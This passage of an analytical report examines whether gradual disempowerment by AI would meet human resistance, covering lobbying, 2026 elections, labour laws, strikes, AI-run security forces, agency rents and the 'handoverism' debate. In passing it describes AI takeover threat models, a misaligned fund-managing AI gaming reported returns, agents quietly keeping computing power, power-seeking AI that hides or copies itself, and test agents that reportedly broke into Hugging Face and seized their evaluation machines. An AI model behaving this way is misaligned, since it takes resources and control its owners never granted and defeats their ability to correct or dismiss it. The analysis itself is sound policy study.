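In the example so far, the buyers whom the purchasing company replaces with software have left quietly. Real buyers might strike, sue, or vote for a candidate who promises to protect their jobs. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave such people out. Jedlička concentrates on two of these accounts, one by Kulveit and colleagues and the other by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes many smaller harms from AI adding up until society collapses.

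Jedlička argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. For instance, an AI company lobbies for looser rules, earns more under them, and then has more to spend on lobbying. Feedback could also slow a handover. Layoffs might anger voters into electing a government that restricts AI, which would then reduce layoffs. Without such feedback, he says, the two accounts show a society sliding into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

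This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice the danger and stop it, and who discuss strikes, boycotts and laws that require human oversight. But they mostly explain why these defences would weaken, and say little about who might organise a revolt or what would happen if it partly succeeded.

### How opposition could change a handover

People respond to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, a company might blame AI for layoffs that its own bad decisions caused, and voters who believe this claim might demand restrictions on software that replaced nobody. Beliefs can also speed up a handover to AI, as when managers stop training staff for work they expect AI to take over.

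Angry voters and workers change little until they organise. Jedlička's examples of organised resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He thinks the skilled professionals AI now threatens may organise better than earlier displaced workers did. But he also expects people whose wages or profits depend on AI to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists". If a company automates its purchasing department, for example, its former buyers may oppose AI while the people who sell and maintain the software defend it.

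Early decisions can be hard to undo. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over the distance between rails, and later builders were bound by the result. A company that has designed its contracts and records around software that does its purchasing would likewise find it expensive to bring back human buyers. Jedlička presents this lock-in as a reason the future depends on particular early choices. Lock-in could also protect human authority, since companies that have hired reviewers and built human approval into their software have less reason to fight a rule requiring it.

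Jedlička also doubts that a handover would happen everywhere at once, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. A company might be allowed to let software dismiss employees in one country but need a manager's signature in another. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the countries that gave up the most human influence would become the most powerful. However, weaker states rarely disappear, so these differences could last a long time.

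The last mechanism is reactance, the psychological term for the urge to win back a freedom that people feel someone is taking away. A customer may be glad to get advice from a chatbot but furious when the company no longer lets anyone speak to a person. Jedlička contrasts this with the attachment that people, especially children, may form to AI companions. Some users might defend AI as they would a friend, while others might come to hate it for telling them what to do.

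He thinks these reactions could redirect AI development before any great technical breakthrough, because people expect one. He calls this the "social singularity", a possibility rather than a forecast. His historical cases illustrate the mechanisms, but he doesn't estimate how strong any of them is. He also accepts that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that a handover could proceed calmly for years before unrest breaks out. His paper gives good reason to doubt that people would stay passive, but little reason to think they would win.

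### Who fights for delegation

Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the people who resist will face other people with more money. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. Firms that profit from AI have a similar reason to oppose rules that would reduce their profits, and they would have more money to spend on opposing them as AI took over more of the economy.

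Defending people in one part of society can also weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People who have lost their jobs can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes, so they have less to threaten it with if it treats them badly. Strikes also lose force, because an employer with capable software loses less when its staff walk out. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps". Companies have more reason to get around a rule when it costs them more money.

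A law that made buyers approve every order would cut the purchasing company's yearly gain from $900,000 to $650,000, and would cost a thousand such companies $250 million a year. They could spend a great deal on defeating the law and still gain overall. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with much at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. The public's loss of influence is spread over millions of people, most of whom would barely notice one company's purchasing rules. The companies also have trouble organising, since each would prefer the others to pay, but they usually have a trade association already.

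If the companies win, they will do so through human lobbyists, lawyers and politicians. Even if Barak and Edelman are right that AI would lose any long political struggle, that wouldn't matter here, because the software only has to be good at purchasing. The strong reading of "AI need not win" is still false in politics, since somebody has to defeat the people who want to restrict delegation. But the AI's own weakness against opponents doesn't limit how far delegation can go.

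Delegation could have human supporters and still lose, because its opponents are people too and may outnumber them. AI's skill at persuasion could help either side, since a union can rent a model as easily as a company can. It would favour delegation mainly if AI companies kept better models for themselves or if richer campaigns could use many more models.

### Money in the 2026 American midterm elections

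Two rival networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million.

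Both networks promote AI, and their money comes largely from the technology industry. A complete victory for Public First would have brought more regulation but would not have ended delegation. People who wanted companies to keep human staff had no network of comparable size.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, to support him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed a prominent opponent without gaining an ally.

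In November, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler note in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

Leading the Future could still claim that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress had won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of its candidates were in safe seats and needed no help. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at competitive races and counted cryptocurrency and AI money together. The two industries' super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve such races with a result. They had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones.

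None of these counts measures how many votes the money changed. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that the Democrats won control of Congress, so some of the Republicans whom AI donors supported would have lost anyway. Winners also do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

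Some resistance came from inside the industry. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped his plan to donate another $25 million. He could have donated the money even if OpenAI's products were less persuasive than its employees, but he needed the employees' goodwill.

The industry's defeats in November did not by themselves restrict any use of AI. NDTV Profit points out that blocking a federal law is easier than passing one, because a bill must pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Companies that want to delegate can therefore lose an election and still avoid new federal rules. But Leading the Future faces the same obstacle, because a national law overriding the states would need those votes too. As long as neither side can pass a federal law, states can write their own.

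Opponents of the data centres that run AI got more definite results. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict their construction. Miller and colleagues report that Democrats in Texas and Ohio who appealed to unease about data centres defeated Republican incumbents for governor and senator.

Such votes can stop a particular building, but they slow delegation only if companies can't build elsewhere and computing becomes more expensive as a result. In the purchasing example, if this raised the AI's cost per decision from $1 to $2, the company's gain would fall only from $9 to $8. Local opposition would have to make computing about ten times as expensive before the company went back to human buyers for that reason alone.

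### Laws that require a human decision

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which limits how employers use software that scores or classifies staff. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on such software to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the software, a person must first confirm the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily", so lawyers will probably argue in court over what the word means.

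People fought this contest on both sides. California's labour federation sponsored the bill, and Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion.

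The new bill also shrank as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes the June version, and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) records the later changes.

| | Version of June 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered by the human check | Discipline, dismissal and "deactivation", which includes shutting a driver out of an app | Discipline and dismissal |
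| What the human reviewer must do | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision |
| What a worker can request | A copy of the last 12 months of data that the software mainly used | A description of the data |

An earlier draft would also have let workers sue for damages. The final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Unions can waive the law's protections in a contract that includes certain other protections.

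The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory, and it did win, though it conceded a good deal. The law keeps one kind of decision at the approval stage, but it doesn't prevent a company from replacing all its buyers with purchasing software. A second law, which Newsom signed the same day, would only require the company to disclose in its mass-layoff notice which jobs it was automating and with what kind of technology.

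Even the approval rule's effect depends on whether employers obey it. Suppose a proper review takes an hour of a manager's time and costs $60. An employer considering only the $500 penalty would skip the review if it thought the chance of paying was below 12 percent. The real risk is higher, because prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. Once someone shows that the employer used such software for a dismissal, the employer also has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. But Kulveit and colleagues are right that a rule that costs money to follow gives companies a reason to look for ways around it.

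European law has had a similar rule for longer. Since 2018 the EU's data protection regulation has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. Several Uber drivers invoked it after the company closed their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but in April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that the human role in some of these decisions was little more than symbolic, though Uber could still use software to detect fraud. The drivers won because an organisation helped them sue and the judges examined what the human reviewers had actually done.

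The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and lending. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Supporters of oversight won that vote, but the EU has since given industry more time by postponing the main duties to December 2027 and later. Until then, the Act slows this kind of delegation only where companies prepare for it early. Even afterwards, it will regulate delegation without preventing it, since a bank that gives a trained employee a stop button can still let the software process every loan application.

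Legislators have banned delegation in a few narrow areas. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited the use of AI to conduct psychotherapy or make treatment decisions in it, with fines of up to $10,000. The state's association of social workers had supported the ban. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork, and people may still confide in ordinary chatbots. The ban therefore preserved licensed therapists' authority over their patients more reliably than it kept people from turning to AI.

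### Workers who can still stop the work

American dockworkers won stronger protection than the Californian unions or the European drivers, although it concerns cranes and vehicles more than AI. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The employers agreed to raise wages by about 62 percent over six years, and the two sides postponed negotiations on automation. They reached an agreement on it in January 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun. The contract, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated terminals and lets employers introduce partly automated equipment only with guarantees for union jobs.

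The union stopped full automation at those ports for the length of the contract and regulated other automation. It didn't need to show that the machines worked badly, because ships had nowhere else to unload that many containers and each day of the strike cost the employers and their customers a lot of money.

Hollywood's writers used the same kind of power in 2023. After a 148-day strike, the studios agreed not to make writers use AI and not to count its output as a writer's work when deciding pay and credit. The contract regulates delegation but still lets writers use AI if the studio consents.

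These cases fit both Jedlička's expectation that people will resist and Kulveit and colleagues' worry that resistance depends on people being needed. Dockworkers could close the ports because employers had not yet automated their work. If they had waited until machines unloaded most of the ships, a strike would have cost the employers much less. Workers who have been mostly replaced can still appeal to voters, but they can no longer stop the work themselves.

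### When soldiers and police can no longer refuse

If strikes, lawsuits and elections all fail, people can still revolt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have to consider this possibility partly because they rely on human soldiers and police. A government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a coup, or an army that stands aside during a revolt. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order. If machines replaced soldiers and police, a government could do without their consent.

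Soldiers' refusal to follow orders has sometimes decided a struggle. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But such refusals don't protect people reliably. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, his superiors removed him, and other soldiers carried out the massacre. The British government easily found soldiers to send against the Luddites.

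An army of people nearly always contains somebody who might refuse an order, while copies of one AI model will tend to behave alike. Suppose a government orders 50 units to fire on a crowd, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. On average five units refuse, and the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. If a single AI model controls all 50 units and also has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 90 percent. The 0.5 percent figure is too low for real soldiers, because they influence one another, and a government may need only some of its units to obey.

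Protesters can't count on AI to refuse orders to act against them, though a model could have been trained to do so. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. If such a model controlled every unit and refused, the government would lose its whole force at once, so a sensible government would test the model beforehand and choose another if it refused. The constitution also doesn't fully cover some models that Anthropic trains for special purposes, and a drone that only follows a target doesn't need a model capable of objecting.

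The adversarial skill the machines would need depends on the task. Guarding a palace gate against an unarmed crowd or firing on people who stay where they are takes sensors, weapons and an order. Human officers can plan the operation, so the machines can remove the soldier's power to refuse without having to outwit anybody.

Finding the organisers of a protest is much harder, because they adapt. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters hid behind umbrellas and masks, pointed lasers at cameras, and used messaging apps to move quickly between districts. Software trained to recognise one week's protest could easily have missed the next. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early, but this would require real skill against opponents who leave their phones at home and announce marches they don't intend to hold.

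Suppose a city of one million people contains 1,000 organisers. The government's software identifies 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, so it picks out 900 organisers and 9,990 other people. If the organisers change their habits and the software then finds only 30 percent of them, 700 remain free while the police still arrest nearly 10,000 innocent people. A democratic government could hardly use such a system. A dictator might accept the false arrests, but the prisoners' families could then join the protest out of reactance.

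A government can avoid much of this contest by being less selective. It can shut down the mobile network and impose a curfew, after which its machines only need to detect that someone is outdoors. Governments have done this without AI, but usually not for long, because workers who can't leave home or use their phones produce very little. The economic side of gradual disempowerment matters most here. If AI ran the factories and generated most of the tax revenue, a government would depend less on the protesters, so it could get by with less skill against them and keep people indoors for months at a much lower cost.

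No government is known to have a security force that could put down a large revolt without people. Even a drone force needs people to repair the drones, supply their parts and maintain their software, and these people can stop working or help the other side. But there may be few of them, which would make their loyalty cheaper to buy. With $100 million, a government could give 100,000 soldiers $1,000 each, or 200 technicians $500,000 each.

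## Whether those who delegate lose control of what they own

The purchasing company can switch off its software whenever it likes. It sets the software's budget, writes its instructions and keeps any savings. A landlord who hires a letting agent doesn't lose the house, and so far the company hasn't lost anything either. The delegation argument therefore needs another step to show how people who own their AI systems, and may dismiss them, could still end up unable to get what they want.

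Economists have studied a similar problem among people for decades. One party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. The agent usually knows more about that work than the principal does, and may want something different.

### What an agent can keep for itself

An agency rent is what an agent gains beyond its normal pay because the principal cannot fully observe or judge its work. Suppose a company hires an agent to negotiate a contract, and a good contract is worth $10,000 to the company. Careful preparation costs the agent $1,000 worth of effort and gives an 80 percent chance of a good contract. Without preparation, the chance is 40 percent. If the company could watch the agent prepare, it would pay $1,000 for the effort. But it sees only the result, so it offers a bonus *b* for a good contract and nothing otherwise. The agent gains by preparing only if

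0.8*b* − $1,000 ≥ 0.4*b*,

which means that the bonus must be at least $2,500. The agent then receives $2,000 on average for $1,000 worth of effort, and the difference of $1,000 is the agency rent. Rival agents can't remove it by accepting a smaller bonus, because they would then have no reason to prepare. They would have to pay the company for the job in advance.

The company still gains $6,000 on average, compared with $4,000 if it offers no bonus and the agent doesn't prepare. It may gain more from a more capable agent. If preparation gave a 95 percent chance of success, a bonus of about $1,820 would be enough. The rent would fall to about $730, and the company's average gain would rise to about $7,770.

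Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, used economic research on agency to dispute Christiano's account of a society that drifts as it pursues measurable targets. Hanson, an economist, finds it plausible that losses to agents grow roughly in proportion to what the agents do. People who get twice as much from AI would also lose about twice as much to it, and would still be better off. He understands Christiano to fear that the losses will outgrow the gains until people are far worse off than before, but he knows of nothing in the research that supports this. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who could hardly be smarter, yet typically find that these agents earn modest rents.

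Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old with a fortune or a kingdom to manage. It is far from obvious that the child does worse with abler advisers, and he suspects the child does better. He thinks anyone who believes AI is different should have to explain why.

His opponents can use his own list of what makes agents hard to manage, which includes hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who coordinate easily. Copies of one AI model might coordinate easily, and a company that has built its records around one system may find it hard to replace. Other features of AI could then make the rents larger even if intelligence itself is harmless.

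Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied with the example of a real twelve-year-old, Edward V, who became king of England in April 1483 with his uncle Richard as protector of the realm. By the end of June, Richard had taken the crown, and Edward later disappeared in the Tower of London. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents whom courts and rivals can punish. Agents who can escape punishment sometimes take everything. The economic models do not show whether future institutions could punish a powerful AI.

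Readers objected that advisers have also overthrown many adult rulers. Showing that a gap in ability makes delegation more dangerous would require comparing how often child and adult rulers lose their thrones. The case also involves a contest, since Richard arrested the king's relatives and had a leading lord beheaded before he could take the crown. A less skilled protector might have failed.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined how far the economic models apply to AI and concluded that the models neither refute Christiano nor give him much support. Despite a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts enforce contracts. Small changes in the assumptions can change the result, so a finding about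 salespeople may not apply to software. Hanson replied that the same complaint could be made about any theory. He is right that unrealistic assumptions don't make a theory useless, but these ones exclude much of what the dispute is about.

Carlier and Davidson also point out that a rent measures only what the agent gains from the job. If an agent saves its bonus, buys a gun and shoots the principal, the rent is still only the bonus. Software may not earn a bonus, but it could keep something else useful to it, such as computing power. If nobody can tell how much computing a task requires, a system that receives 100 hours for a task that needs 80 has 20 hours left for its own purposes.

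Christiano said, when asked, that his scenario didn't depend on unusually large rents. He was worried about what AI systems might later do with ordinary ones. Suppose AI agents keep 1 percent of the wealth they manage each year, invest it as well as they invest the rest, and nobody takes it back. If all wealth grows by 5 percent a year and the owners spend none of theirs, the agents hold half of it after 69 years, although the owners have become more than 14 times richer. The owners have done well by Hanson's standard, since delegation made them rich, but they now share every large decision about the use of wealth with agents whose goals differ from theirs.

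The agents in this example could take resources without defeating anyone, but they would still have to keep them. A company that found its software hoarding computing power could reclaim that power unless the software could hide or defend it.

### Income for owners who no longer work

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, asks why AI systems would come to own anything. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that if AI earns no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human.

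Suppose 100 people have a combined income of $10 million a year. Wages account for $6 million, and the other $4 million goes to the ten of them who own all the capital. Then AI takes over the work and doubles output. The group's total income rises to $20 million, but all of it goes to the ten owners, and the other ninety receive only what the owners or the state give them.

Even if AI systems earned wages, Davidson thinks they might save little. Anyone can copy an AI cheaply, so the copies would compete until their pay barely covered the computing power they ran on. A government could also tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people. He also doesn't see why competition would favour AI that owns capital, since an owner who wants to compete can let AI run a business without oversight and still collect the profits.

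This is a serious problem for the claim that everyone loses economic power. Davidson agrees that the ninety people without capital are in danger of losing their influence to the ten, but he objects to the conclusion that the ten lose theirs too.

Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Wage earners who lose their savings can recover by working, but people who live entirely on investments have no such fallback, so a change in the law or a corrupt court could ruin them. Another participant pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. That has become less true since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), though permission to buy shares is little use to people without the money to buy them.

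Kulveit also argued that an owner can lose control while keeping legal title. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name. Medieval kings had considerable say in how officials collected and spent taxes, while the present king has almost none. A family that formally owns an automated company might be in a similar position if it received an allowance but no longer understood or influenced what the company did.

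The history of kings is weaker support for this than it seems. As another reader replied to Kulveit, British kings did not give up their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and later monarchs knew what could happen if they resisted. If AI took control from owners in the same way, some owners would have to lose a contest before the rest gave in.

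The same reader suggested a calmer parallel with eighteenth-century France, where aristocrats read Voltaire, who was wittier than the writers on their own side, and some came to believe in giving up power. AI might persuade owners in a similar way if it wrote most of what they read. But writing talent was scarce in Voltaire's time. With AI, people who want to keep control may be able to pay for only 1 percent of the writing and still get essays as entertaining as the other 99 percent. Persuasion would then be a contest between human groups that can buy similar skill, and the owners would decide who won.

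### Whether leaders would see it coming

Davidson raises the same objection about politics. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the most powerful countries. If AI is aligned, meaning it tries to do what the people it acts for want, these leaders can ask it whether their decisions will make them lose power. They are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to respond. Davidson finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese presidents would lose control under these conditions.

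Davidson thinks everyone could lose power even if developers solve alignment. But he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If those outcomes had a 20 percent chance, for example, this one would have about a 2 percent chance. He did not base the guess on a calculation, and he says he spent only a couple of days on the question. The guess is useful mainly for showing how little of the danger he thinks would remain if AI did what its owners wanted.

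Several replies challenge his picture of leaders. In one, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author wrote that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Leaders who refused such a bargain might lose ground in the meantime to those who accepted it. Even leaders who would all gain from an agreement may fail to reach one because they can't decide how to divide the gains. Others in the discussion noted that politicians already choose bad advisers, so leaders might ignore a truthful AI even if one were available.

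The researcher Ryan Greenblatt relies less on cooperation than Davidson does. He suggests that people could have AI representatives that pursue their interests and warn them of threats to their power. For example, a shareholder's representative would explain that a proposed change to a company's rules would leave shareholders with no say, and the shareholder would vote against it. Selfishness would be enough to protect them, even if they never reached an agreement with anyone.

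Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and governments will have AI representatives too, and better ones than individuals have. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still human and can be outsmarted. In future, that person's cheap model might face one running on a thousand times as much computing power. A company's AI agents can also share information and follow a common plan, whereas millions of people want different things. Kulveit thinks that personal representatives would help somewhat but that people would also need a state committed to preserving their influence.

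In Anthropic's bargaining experiment, the weaker model got worse prices and its users didn't notice, which gives Kulveit's argument some support. But the argument is much stronger for customers and citizens than for a company's owners. A reader asked Kulveit why a company would do things catastrophic for its own shareholders, who can also use its AI. Elsewhere, Kulveit has answered that chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them.

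How convincing this is depends on who owns the company. A founder with a majority of the votes can replace the board within weeks, and would probably do so after learning that the company had begun to ignore them. A million small shareholders could also replace the board together, but each has little reason to read the warning. Davidson's argument from ownership is therefore much stronger for founders and autocrats than for people who hold a few shares through a pension fund.

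### What changes if the AI is misaligned

Kulveit and Davidson also mean different things by alignment. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes reasonably well. Davidson thinks such AI would remove most of the danger. An AI might serve the state as an institution, the president personally, or each citizen, and each option leads to a very different future. A government whose AI obeyed only the president would be close to a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to resist it.

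If AI reliably serves its owners, people who own little are the most likely to lose influence. Buyers who have lost their jobs can vote for taxes on capital, and the owners can spend money to defeat them. That is a contest between groups of people, like the fights over the Californian law and the midterm elections, with AI helping its owners.

Davidson adds that nobody has to plan this outcome. The owners can let markets work until everyone else has little left to bargain with. He worries more about a few people using AI to seize power, because that would concentrate power further.

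Owners themselves can also gradually lose control if AI is misaligned but doesn't seek power. Suppose AI manages a pension fund and has learned from training to produce good reported returns. It prefers assets that are rarely appraised, since their reported prices seldom fall. It doesn't lie when asked about them, and it would let the trustees dismiss it. But the trustees see good figures every year and have no reason to ask. No contest takes place, because the AI isn't trying to stop anyone from taking control back. This resembles the drift towards measurable goals in Part I of Christiano's essay, though Davidson imagines somewhat better alignment.

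In his scenario of how far such a drift might go, around twenty companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Those who delegate the most gain ground on their rivals, and they come to believe that letting AI pursue its own preferences is harmless or even admirable. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings. Eventually people have to use superintelligent AI to compete, although more than 99 percent of what it produces serves its own aims. The owners are still comfortable, so they have little selfish reason to stop.

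Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks something so extreme is unlikely. One of his reasons is that the drift requires AI to stay moderately misaligned for years, and it may not. If AI is aligned enough to do honest research, its owners can set millions of copies to work on improving alignment, and each improvement makes the next one easier. But if it is misaligned enough to sabotage that work, it has begun to resist its owners.

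That argument assumes the owners look for the fault and can recognise a repair. The pension trustees don't know anything is wrong, and a more honest AI might report lower returns than the one they have. They would have to give up higher reported returns now to avoid a loss they can't see. The drift is possible, but nobody has shown how often owners would miss the problem for that long.

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep control that nobody granted. If an AI does this, its owner can no longer count on being able to dismiss it. The AI may hide what it is doing, copy itself to other computers, or persuade some of the owner's staff to protect it, and the owner will respond. The contest objection then applies again, because the AI gets its way only if it does better than people who adapt to it.

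Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, now puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He expects such an AI to have advantages in hacking, politics, persuasion, drones and new weapons. This is his judgement, and the evidence has limits. AISI's hacking tests, for instance, had no active defenders. He also points to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take control of everything.

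Earlier delegation would help a power-seeking AI, even though it doesn't remove the contest. Richard could arrest the young king's relatives partly because he already commanded men and held an office that others obeyed. An AI that already pays suppliers and directs staff would start with passwords, money and a record of good service, so it would need less adversarial skill than an AI that had to acquire these from outside.

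### Handing over on purpose

Some writers argue that people should hand over control, though this report has so far treated losing it as a harm. Davidson himself says that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He compares letting people keep every important decision to letting a ten-year-old make those decisions. A patient who lets a good surgeon decide how to operate gives up a choice but is more likely to recover, which is what the patient wants.

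In a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI that thinks about moral philosophy and sometimes changes its priorities when it encounters a better argument. The blogger thinks this would be much better than keeping human control or making today's values permanent.

The proposal to let AI revise its values is attractive because people today are probably wrong about something, as the people who confidently defended slavery were, and AI that only obeyed its owners would carry out their mistakes very efficiently. But the proposal gives up part of what made delegation safe in Davidson's argument. A surgeon pursues the patient's goal, whereas an AI that revises its values may come to reject the goals of the people who appointed it, and is meant to do so if it finds good enough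 reasons. Those people would have to decide beforehand whether they could still dismiss it. Keeping that right would leave them with the final decision even when they were wrong, while giving it up would mean that nobody could correct the AI if it reached a bad conclusion.

Handing over decisions is also different from handing over trust. A tax office can let AI process every return but keep the records and staff it needs to reverse a mistake. A comment on *types of handoff to ais* describes the opposite arrangement, in which a president makes every decision personally but relies on briefings that an AI wrote. The president is then trusting the AI with control over the options.

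The people in charge may hand control to AI for reasons other than the quality of its judgement. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that they might do so because humans would decide too slowly to deal with an outside danger, such as a rival laboratory about to build AI that nobody controls. They would be giving up control willingly, but only because they feared losing to someone else.

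In November 2026 a public argument broke out over "handoverism", the view that humanity will, or should, give AI control over its future. According to Parekh, the writer Scott Alexander defended several versions of a handover in *Against Against Handover*. In one, voters elect "President Claude". In another, a godlike AI arranges the world as it sees fit. In a third, the "Parliament of Angels", each person has an AI representative that votes as the person would after thousands of hours of study. People would remain the principals in that parliament, so it is closer to Greenblatt's proposal than to rule by AI.

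In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, attacks the idea that humans will inevitably lose their primacy. He thinks many people who build AI believe this, even if they dislike the prospect. A citizen keeps the right to vote when a neighbour has better judgement, and Ball sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. His case therefore doesn't depend on people making better decisions than machines.

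Ball's argument answers people who justify a handover purely by AI's competence. It is weaker against a handover that people choose, since the right to run one's own life normally includes the right to let somebody else run part of it. Ball would have to explain why a country may not vote to do the same. He could answer that a vote to give up control for good also binds citizens who voted against it and children who could not vote.

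Late that month, the news site Axios reported that executives at other AI companies were criticising a view they considered common inside Anthropic, that people should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* recounts that Axios also described an old company slide whose vision for a better world was a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei denied wanting anything of the kind. In his full reply, reproduced in *Being Against Handoverism*, he writes that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea" and that no gain in efficiency could justify giving up self-government.

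Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts Amodei's disavowal because of his earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo, who opposes a handover and roughly estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports one, with more support inside AI companies.

Amodei's reply mostly doesn't address the delegation argument, whether or not he is sincere. He distinguishes AI that governs from AI that drives a car, designs a drug or writes a whole program, and he is willing to accept much of the latter. An executive who rejects rule by AI could still grant every ordinary permission of this kind, and Ball and Kulveit worry that many such permissions could add up to something nobody approved.

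People who want to hand power to an AI would still have to win a contest. To become president, Claude would need to beat human candidates, so an AI that was bad at politics would probably lose unless its human supporters campaigned well. A company or government could hand over power without a vote, but it would then have to overcome everyone who objected. According to Williams, handing power to AI is extremely unpopular with the public.

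## Whether delegated control can be taken back without a fight

Suppose the purchasing company regrets giving its software so much authority. Its managers can change the software's permissions in an afternoon, and the software does nothing to stop them. But by then the buyers who used to do the work may have left, suppliers may expect an answer within seconds, and a rival may still be saving money with the same software. This is the hardest test of the strong reading of "AI need not win" because, although the managers delegated without a contest, the arrangement may last only if somebody wins one against the people who want to end it.

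### What it costs to go back

A company has a reason to reverse a delegation when

*B* > *K* + *C*.

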